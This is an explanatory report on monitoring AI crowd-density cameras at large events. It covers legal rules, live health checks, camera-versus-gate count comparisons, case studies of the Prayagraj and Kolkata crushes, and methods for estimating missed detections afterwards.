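These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. The ban on real-time identification and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot already apply. Unless their design changes significantly, systems that public authorities bring into use before the delayed duties start have until August 2030 to comply, six months after the Winter Games in the French Alps.

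### The position in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so police rely on general powers, data-protection law, human-rights law and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. Testing for bias is therefore a legal duty, although no law sets an acceptable difference between groups.

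In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition was lawful, rejecting a challenge by Big Brother Watch and a man whom the system had wrongly identified. The ruling doesn't certify the software's error rates, and another force with looser rules couldn't safely rely on it.

The British government was working on a new legal framework for facial recognition when Reuters reported on the case in May. Until it takes effect, a police force planning an event has to set its own limits on the watchlist, the locations and the alert threshold. A private organiser who wants facial recognition at the gates can't rely on the police's legal powers and needs a separate justification under data-protection law.

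### Pass marks and methods in technical standards

Some technical standards set a performance requirement that a system must meet, such as football's one-second limit for confirming a goal. Most AI standards instead set out procedures. ISO/IEC 19795-1 explains how to measure and report the errors of biometric systems, but it leaves the acceptable error rate to the buyer. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified supplier's software can still perform badly at a particular venue.

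The AI Act depends on European standards to define what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice, and a supplier that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the legal duties they cover. Their delay was a main reason for the new dates. Even the finished standards are unlikely to set a single detection rate that suits every crowd, camera and venue.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, does set numerical limits on failures. For a safety function in frequent use, its lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The concert's software is expected to miss two episodes in six hours, or one every three hours. If the organisers counted each miss as a dangerous failure, the software's failure rate would be more than 30,000 times that limit. The software can still be useful as advice to operators, but the barriers, the limit on ticket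 numbers and the stewards have to keep the crowd safe without it.

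## Monitoring the live event and reviewing it afterwards

After the concert's doors open, someone has to keep checking that the software works as it did in the tests. The four operators are busy with alerts, so the organisers give this job to a technician with a separate screen. The control-room supervisor watches how well the operators are keeping up.

| What to watch | Sign of trouble | Who watches | First response |
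|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the newest picture from each camera | Over 5 s | Technician | Mark the area as unwatched and give it to an operator |
| Change between successive pictures | None for 15 s | Technician | The same |
| Time from picture to density estimate | Over 10 s | Technician | Analyse only the ten most important cameras |
| Alerts per camera | Far from that camera's usual rate | Technician | Look at the picture |
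| Age of the oldest unchecked alert | Over 30 s | Supervisor | Put another trained person on alerts |
| Camera count against gate count | Outside the agreed tolerance | Supervisor | Find out which count is wrong |

A frozen picture can have a fresh time stamp if the network equipment stamps each copy as it arrives. Comparing successive pictures catches this, because camera sensors add slight random noise, so two real pictures are almost never identical. Heavy compression can remove the noise, so a live picture of an empty area at night may look frozen. A small blinking lamp at the edge of the view prevents this mistake.

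Delay can build up without any part breaking. Each of the 50 cameras sends a picture every five seconds, so the server has to analyse ten a second. If heat slows it to nine, one picture a second joins the queue. The results are ten seconds late after a minute and a half, and 67 seconds late after ten minutes. The density map still looks healthy because it keeps changing. Engineers can prevent the queue by programming the software to discard old pictures and analyse only the newest. Each camera then gets an estimate every 5.6 seconds instead of every five, which does little harm.

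The operators' backlog is easier to judge by the age of the oldest alert than by the number waiting. Suppose 12 alerts arrive together and each check takes 30 seconds. The four operators finish the last four checks after 90 seconds, which is 30 seconds over the time budget. If the software puts the highest densities first, the less urgent alerts are the ones that wait.

### Telling a safe crowd from a dead system

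When no alerts arrive, the crowd may be safe or the software may have stopped detecting anything. A camera's usual alert rate helps to tell which, but only if the camera raises alerts often. In the shadow run, the software raised 44 false alerts an hour, slightly less than one per camera. If alerts come at random, a camera that averages one an hour has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of raising none in a given hour, so an hour without alerts is weak evidence of a fault. A camera over a crowded bar that averages six an hour has only a 0.25% chance (e⁻⁶) of raising none, so an hour without alerts is worth checking.

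A test signal shows more quickly whether the software can still recognise a crowd. The server's five-second signal shows only that the server is running, so the engineers add a 51st video channel and play 40 seconds of a packed crowd through it every ten minutes. An alert labelled "test" should appear within 30 seconds.

However, the recorded crowd doesn't pass through a real camera, so the test can't reveal a banner hanging over a lens. Playing the recording on a real camera's channel would leave that camera's area unwatched. Leaving off the label would test the operators too, but stewards might then close a gate because of a crowd that doesn't exist, so that kind of test belongs in a rehearsal.

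People therefore have to check a sample of the cameras that have raised no alert. Every ten minutes, the technician looks at the pictures from five of these cameras and estimates the crowd density before looking at the software's figure, so that it doesn't influence the estimate. At 30 seconds a picture, this takes two and a half minutes. Working through the cameras in order covers all 50 in 100 minutes, whereas picking five at random each time would leave about a third unchecked after 100 minutes (0.9¹⁰ = 35%). The places where the crowd gets densest need to be checked in every round. An automatic measure of how much the pictures have changed can't replace these checks, because in the drone study it didn't predict lost accuracy.

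### When the cameras and the gates disagree

The best check on an AI crowd count is a count that doesn't depend on the cameras. At the Maha Kumbh, staff checked the AI-based total against rail and bus data. The control room's head explained in Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela* that this total came from adding up AI counts at the site's inlets and interpolating from them. Transport data can expose a large error in the overall total but can't show that one path is overcrowded. Detecting that requires a second count of the same area at the same time.

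The concert has a fenced standing area of 6,000 square metres in front of the stage. Stewards at its gates count people in and out with hand-held clickers and radio the totals every five minutes. During the shadow run, the camera total matched the gate total on average, and the gap between them had a standard deviation of 1.5%.

The organisers have to choose how large a gap to accept. With 72 comparisons in six hours, a tolerance of two standard deviations would give about three false alarms an evening, while three standard deviations, or 4.5%, would give one every five evenings. The larger tolerance also has to be safe. If the cameras count 4.5% too few people, the alert set at four people per square metre goes off when the true density is 4.2. At the rate of crowding assumed earlier, this delays the alert by 28 seconds, just within the 30-second margin in the time budget.

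| Time | Gate count | Camera count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 12,500 | 12,350 | −1.2% |
| 20:30 | 14,000 | 13,580 | −3.0% |
| 21:00 | 15,000 | 13,800 | −8.0% |
| 21:05 | 15,200 | 12,600 | −17.1% |

The gap is the camera count minus the gate count, divided by the gate count. At 21:05 it is (12,600 − 15,200) / 15,200 = −17.1%.

If the gap exceeds 4.5% during the event, an operator immediately looks at the densest places and the technician checks the health signals. If the next comparison is also outside the tolerance, or any single gap exceeds 10%, the supervisor assumes that the higher count is right, stops entry to the area and switches the operators to manual working. Engineers look for the cause afterwards, because a crowd can become dangerous while they investigate.

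At 21:00 the pictures are arriving on time and the test alert works. Five minutes later the camera count has dropped by 1,200, although the gate counts show 200 more people inside. That many people could only have left through an emergency exit, and the steward there has seen nobody leave. A spotter then counts 41 people in a marked patch of ten square metres, where the software counts 29. The stage lights went down at 20:55, and the software is missing people in the dark.

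The densest spots in a crowd can reach twice the average density, so an average of 2.5 people per square metre, which sounds comfortable, could mean 5 in places. The spotter's patch is already at 4.1, and there has been no alert.

The spot counts are useful even when the gate and camera totals match, because the density map can still be wrong. If the software counts too many people at the back and too few at the front, the errors cancel in the total and the dangerous area at the front still looks safe.

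### Changing settings during the event

One way to compensate for the dark stage is to lower the alert level at the front from four to three people per square metre. Because the software misses 29% of people, an alert would then come at a true density of 4.2. On recordings from the shadow run, the lower level raised false alerts from the usual 44 an hour to 58, within the limit of 60. The organisers have to test such changes beforehand because nobody could work this out during the event.

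| Change | Who approves it | How staff reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower an alert level to a value already tested | Supervisor | The supervisor restores it after a new spot count |
| Raise an alert level | Safety officer | The software restores the old level after 15 minutes |
| Re-aim a camera | Supervisor, once an operator is watching the area | The technician returns it to its marked position and checks the ground measurements |
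| Install a new software version or let the model adapt | Nobody | Staff use the fallback instead |

Raising an alert threshold needs a more senior person because it hides alerts. Operators will most want to raise it when many alerts are arriving, which may also be when conditions in the crowd are most dangerous. A raised threshold should return to its previous value automatically, in case everyone forgets to reset it. A lowered threshold should stay until someone cancels it, because an automatic reset could remove the extra protection while the reason for it, such as a dark stage, remains.

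A log should record each change to a setting, with the time, the reason and the names of the people who made and approved it. Otherwise, reviewers who find that the system missed a crowd won't know whether the software was at fault or somebody had changed a setting.

### Fake passes at the 2026 World Cup

People who want to get past a check respond to the organisers' changes. At a conference covered by Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), FIFA's Max Escate said that fraudulent credentials at the 2026 World Cup improved week by week. In the first week they didn't resemble FIFA's. In the second they looked more like the real ones, but their QR codes didn't work. Later, both the passes and the codes became increasingly convincing.

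Escate gave no numbers and, in Police1's account, did not mention AI checking the passes. The pattern would still be a serious problem for any automatic check developed with the first week's fakes. It would raise fewer alerts as the forgeries improved, and staff could mistake this for a drop in fraud. To see whether the check still worked, organisers could send testers to the gates each week with copies of the latest passes guards had seized.

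People without tickets also moved from one entrance to another after guards turned them away. If each gate stops a fake pass 90% of the time, a person who tries five gates has a 41% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁵). FIFA used a shared online platform to make this harder. A security officer photographed one person who kept trying different entrances and posted the picture on the platform. Police from England recognised the person from similar conduct there. The platform had more than 4,000 users in three countries, compared with 500 to 700 at the previous year's Club World Cup.

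Police1 also reports that many spikes in threats came after the final whistle. Monitoring staff therefore need to stay on duty after an event ends, which at the concert is also when 60,000 people will be leaving.

### The Prayagraj crush of January 2025

Warnings of the crush at the Maha Kumbh in Prayagraj apparently came in time. A senior police officer described the sequence of events in a Reuters report by Sharma and Patel, *Moments before deadly stampede at India’s Maha Kumbh, devotees pleaded to open*.

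| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 23:00 on 28 January | First alert of a crowd surge on police systems |
| About 00:45 on 29 January | Second alert; police have already sent extra forces |
| About 01:15 | First report of casualties |

The Reuters report doesn't attribute these alerts to AI. The anonymous official who told Context about timely alerts credited AI cameras but gave no times. If both accounts are right, the police had two and a quarter hours between the first warning and the first casualty report, and a faster or more accurate model would have helped little.

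People on the riverbank also knew about the danger. In a video described in Lokmat Times' *Maha Kumbh Stampede* (2025), a senior official walks among sleeping pilgrims with a loudspeaker and urges them to bathe at once because of the risk of a stampede.

It is less clear that the staff could have done anything effective. The police told Sharma and Patel that the crowd of 80 million was four times the size they had expected. The main path to the bathing area was 50 metres wide, with barricades on both sides to keep other routes free for ascetics, police vehicles and ambulances. A woman whose mother and sister-in-law died said that people stood suffocating for almost an hour and begged police to open the barricades. A density alert can't help people in a crush like this unless someone has the authority to open another route and knows where it leads.

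If alerts come "from every junction", as the official put it, they may all be correct and still not show where to send a limited number of officers. A second official told Context that while police rushed to the confluence of the rivers, another crush began across the water, where few officers were left. Ranking the alerts by how fast density was rising might have helped, as might holding some officers in reserve until a second place needed them.

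Information also had to pass through several people. According to Hindustan Times' *AI surveillance to prevent future tragedies at Maha Kumbh after stampede*, nearly 400 staff watched the feeds and colour-coded data and reported what they saw to radio teams covering 13 grids, who relayed it to teams on the ground. The control centre's head said that pilgrims had breached barriers and that staff had contained the situation quickly. No published log records how long a message took to reach the ground teams.

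The official account of the disaster may be incomplete. A BBC investigation (2025) verified 82 deaths, against an official toll of 37, and found evidence of crushes at four places, although the state's chief minister had acknowledged only one. One of the four was three to four kilometres from the main site, and a woman said that her husband died there at about eight in the morning, almost seven hours after the first casualty report. If a system raised an alert for only one of four crushes, its detection rate is 25%, but an evaluator who knows only about that crush will calculate 100%. Evaluators therefore need to compile the list of real events from hospitals, families and witnesses as well as from the organisation whose system is under review.

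The state appointed a judicial commission, which was supposed to report within a month. Fifteen months after the crush, the Allahabad High Court still described its findings as forthcoming and refused to make families wait for them before receiving compensation, according to The Indian Express' *Dispose of ex gratia claims within 30 days of filing* (2026). A former police officer concluded that the technology, "even AI", had not enabled the authorities to prevent overcrowding, according to Krishnan's *India* (2025). The overcrowding did happen, but without the alert logs nobody outside the police can tell how much of the failure was due to the software.

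### The Kolkata crush of October 2026

There is no public evidence that an AI system was monitoring the Chorbagan pandal in Kolkata when people died in a crush there. Mint reports that the city's police use AI to analyse thousands of camera feeds and raise density alerts. The day after the crush, the state's chief minister inspected live feeds tracking crowd density around major pandals, according to Webindia123's *West Bengal CM Adhikari visits central control rooms to review crowd management* (2026). Neither report shows that the system covered Chorbagan on the evening of the crush or raised an alert there.

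Investigators found that 17 of the pandal's own 30 cameras did not work, including two of the three at the exit, according to Kumari's *Kolkata stampede probe hits blind spot*. But ETV Bharat's *Kolkata Stampede* (2026) cites police as saying that footage was missing from 16 of about 32 cameras in and around the pandal.

A failed recorder can lose footage even when the cameras work. Police seized two video recorders that were supposed to hold footage from 14 and 16 cameras, but recovered recordings from only 13 cameras, all on one recorder. The rest could be missing because cameras failed or because the other recorder did. Playing back ten seconds from each of the 30 cameras before opening would have taken five minutes and revealed any fault that already existed.

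The crush happened at about 7.40 pm. Gulf News' *Kolkata stampede* describes a video in which an announcer tells visitors to leave because the pandal is collapsing. At the time of that report, investigators hadn't established whether the warning was accurate or had caused the crush. Kumari later reported that police considered the warning false and the crucial factor in the crush.

Other evidence suggests that the crowd was already in danger. One survivor said people inside wouldn't go out into the heavy rain, while those at the entrance kept pushing in to escape it. After visiting the site, the retired judge chairing the state's inquiry pointed to very narrow routes and poor lighting, and said police had told the panel that the emergency exit was closed, according to Prokerala's *Kolkata Puja stampede* (2026). The police also have an interest in the answer, because investigators are questioning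 officers who were on duty there. The inquiry had three months to report from its appointment in late October, according to The Hans India's *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede* (2026), so its findings aren't due until January 2027.

Mint reported, without giving a source, that heavy rain cuts head-detection accuracy by more than 65%, but this doesn't explain the deaths. The article doesn't state which software or crowd density the figure applies to. If software missed 65% of people, a crowd of eight per square metre would be counted as 2.8, too few to trigger an alert set at four. But the figure is for crowds out in the rain, whereas videos from Chorbagan show people trapped in a covered passage. The loss of accuracy would matter only if cameras were counting people there, which nobody has shown.

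An accurate count could have prompted staff to stop entry before the announcement, but it couldn't have detected the announcement itself, which someone in the control room would have had to hear and correct. The authorities' rules for the next festival, Kali Puja, address both problems, according to a November 2026 report in Bengali by ETV Bharat. Organisers must stop admitting people when the pressure becomes dangerous, keep emergency exits unlocked, provide backup lighting, make calm and specific announcements, and appoint an incident coordinator. The rules as reported don't require anyone to check that the cameras are recording.

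### Estimating misses from the recordings

After the concert, reviewers can use the alert log to count how many alerts were correct. Finding every incident the system missed would mean watching all 300 hours of video, which is too much, so they can estimate the number of misses from a sample of the footage.

Reviewers first divide each camera's recording into 30-second stretches, 36,000 in all. They look at every stretch with an alert, a large share of those in which the software's estimate came close to the alert level, and a smaller share of the rest. In this invented example, the software detected 18 episodes that lasted five stretches each.

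| Stretches | Total | Reviewed | Dangerous crowding found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an alert | 354 | 354 | 90 | 90 |
| No alert, estimate of 3–4 per m² | 1,200 | 300 | 6 | 24 |
| No alert, estimate below 3 per m² | 34,446 | 600 | 0 | 0, but possibly as many as 172 |

The software detected an estimated 90 of 114 dangerous stretches, or 79%. But by the rule of three, the miss rate in the bottom row could be up to 0.5%, which would mean another 172 missed stretches and a detection rate of only 31%. Reviewing 6,000 quiet stretches instead of 600 would reduce the 172 possible misses to 17 and raise the lower detection rate from 31% to 69%. At five seconds a picture, the review would take one person a little over eight hours, which is little work for a system that people's safety depends on.

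Given the six misses in the middle row, the true total there could be anywhere from about 9 to 52. Neighbouring stretches tend to show the same crowd, so all these limits are too optimistic. Reviewers should play the video around each miss to find out whether it belongs to a separate episode or to one that the software detected late, because a late alert needs a different repair from a missing one.

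The reviewers shouldn't see the software's estimates while they label the pictures, and a second person should label some of the same pictures to show how often people disagree. The reviewers also have to save the sample before the recorders overwrite it, and save the alert log, the software version and every change of settings with it.

### Near misses and serious incidents

Deaths are too rare to measure improvement by, so the review should also record near misses. The concert's organisers could count any patch of the crowd denser than five people per square metre, any alert left waiting for more than two minutes, and any cancelled alert that staff still acted on. They would also note what ended each one, because a steward closing a gate shows that the plan worked, but if the crowd thinned out for no known reason, the same situation could end in harm next time.

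Prayagraj had a near miss on 14 January 2025, two weeks before the fatal crush. Pilgrims rushed into the water from a spot reserved for ascetics, and the commotion lasted about 20 minutes. ThePrint's *Crowd science isn’t a mystery. Kumbh stampede was preventable*, an opinion piece by a reporter who fell and was hurt that day, calls it a forewarning and puts the crowd on 29 January, the day of the crush, at twice the size. Staff could have reviewed the incident overnight to establish how long the alert took to reach the riverbank and what they would do with twice as many people. The festival's control centre instead planned to analyse its AI data and revise its alert thresholds after the event, its head told Hindustan Times. At a six-week event, that is too late to protect most of the people who attend.

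Serious incidents need a faster report. ThePrint notes that the administration took nearly 16 hours to hold its first briefing and release a death toll. The concert's safety officer should tell the police, the venue's regulator and the software supplier the same night, even if the cause is unknown. The first report need only cover when the crowding began, when the alert came, who received it and what they did. Someone who works for neither the organiser nor the supplier should copy the logs before engineers restart or repair anything, since each has a reason to prefer a particular explanation.

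### What the next event may reuse

The concert's organisers can reuse test results at the next event if the software version, camera positions, lighting and type of crowd are the same. If one of these changes, they should repeat the tests that depend on it. For example, if the stage design is new, they should test again in the dark, but the gate stewards can keep the same counting method. The organisers can also add the labelled recordings to the test set.

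Prayagraj has expanded its system without publishing such a review. At the Magh Mela, the smaller annual festival there, 197 of 400 cameras had AI in 2026, and engineers were testing new functions during the event, according to Hindustan Times' *Magh Mela*. Officials reported 95% accuracy in tracking people, but that figure doesn't show how many dangerous crowds the system would miss. One new function flags anyone who visits the same place more than six times in 30 minutes, which would include tea sellers and volunteers. Testing it in the background is reasonable, but its alerts shouldn't take operators' time away from density alerts.

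Hindustan Times' *AI-powered surveillance to bolster security and crowd management in Magh Mela 2027* reports that all of the festival's more than 450 cameras are to have AI in 2027. The festival opens on 14 January, so there is little time left to use anything the commission might publish about 2025.

Nashik, which hosts its own Kumbh in 2027, plans about 5,500 cameras and has begun a pilot of AI crowd counting, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nashik*. Thresholds from Prayagraj's 50-metre path may not suit Nashik's streets and river steps, so the city has to set its own. It could directly use Prayagraj's alert log for the night of 28 January, with the time of each radio message and each barrier that police opened or kept shut. Nashik's staff could replay that night in an exercise to see whether they would have found somewhere for the crowd to go.
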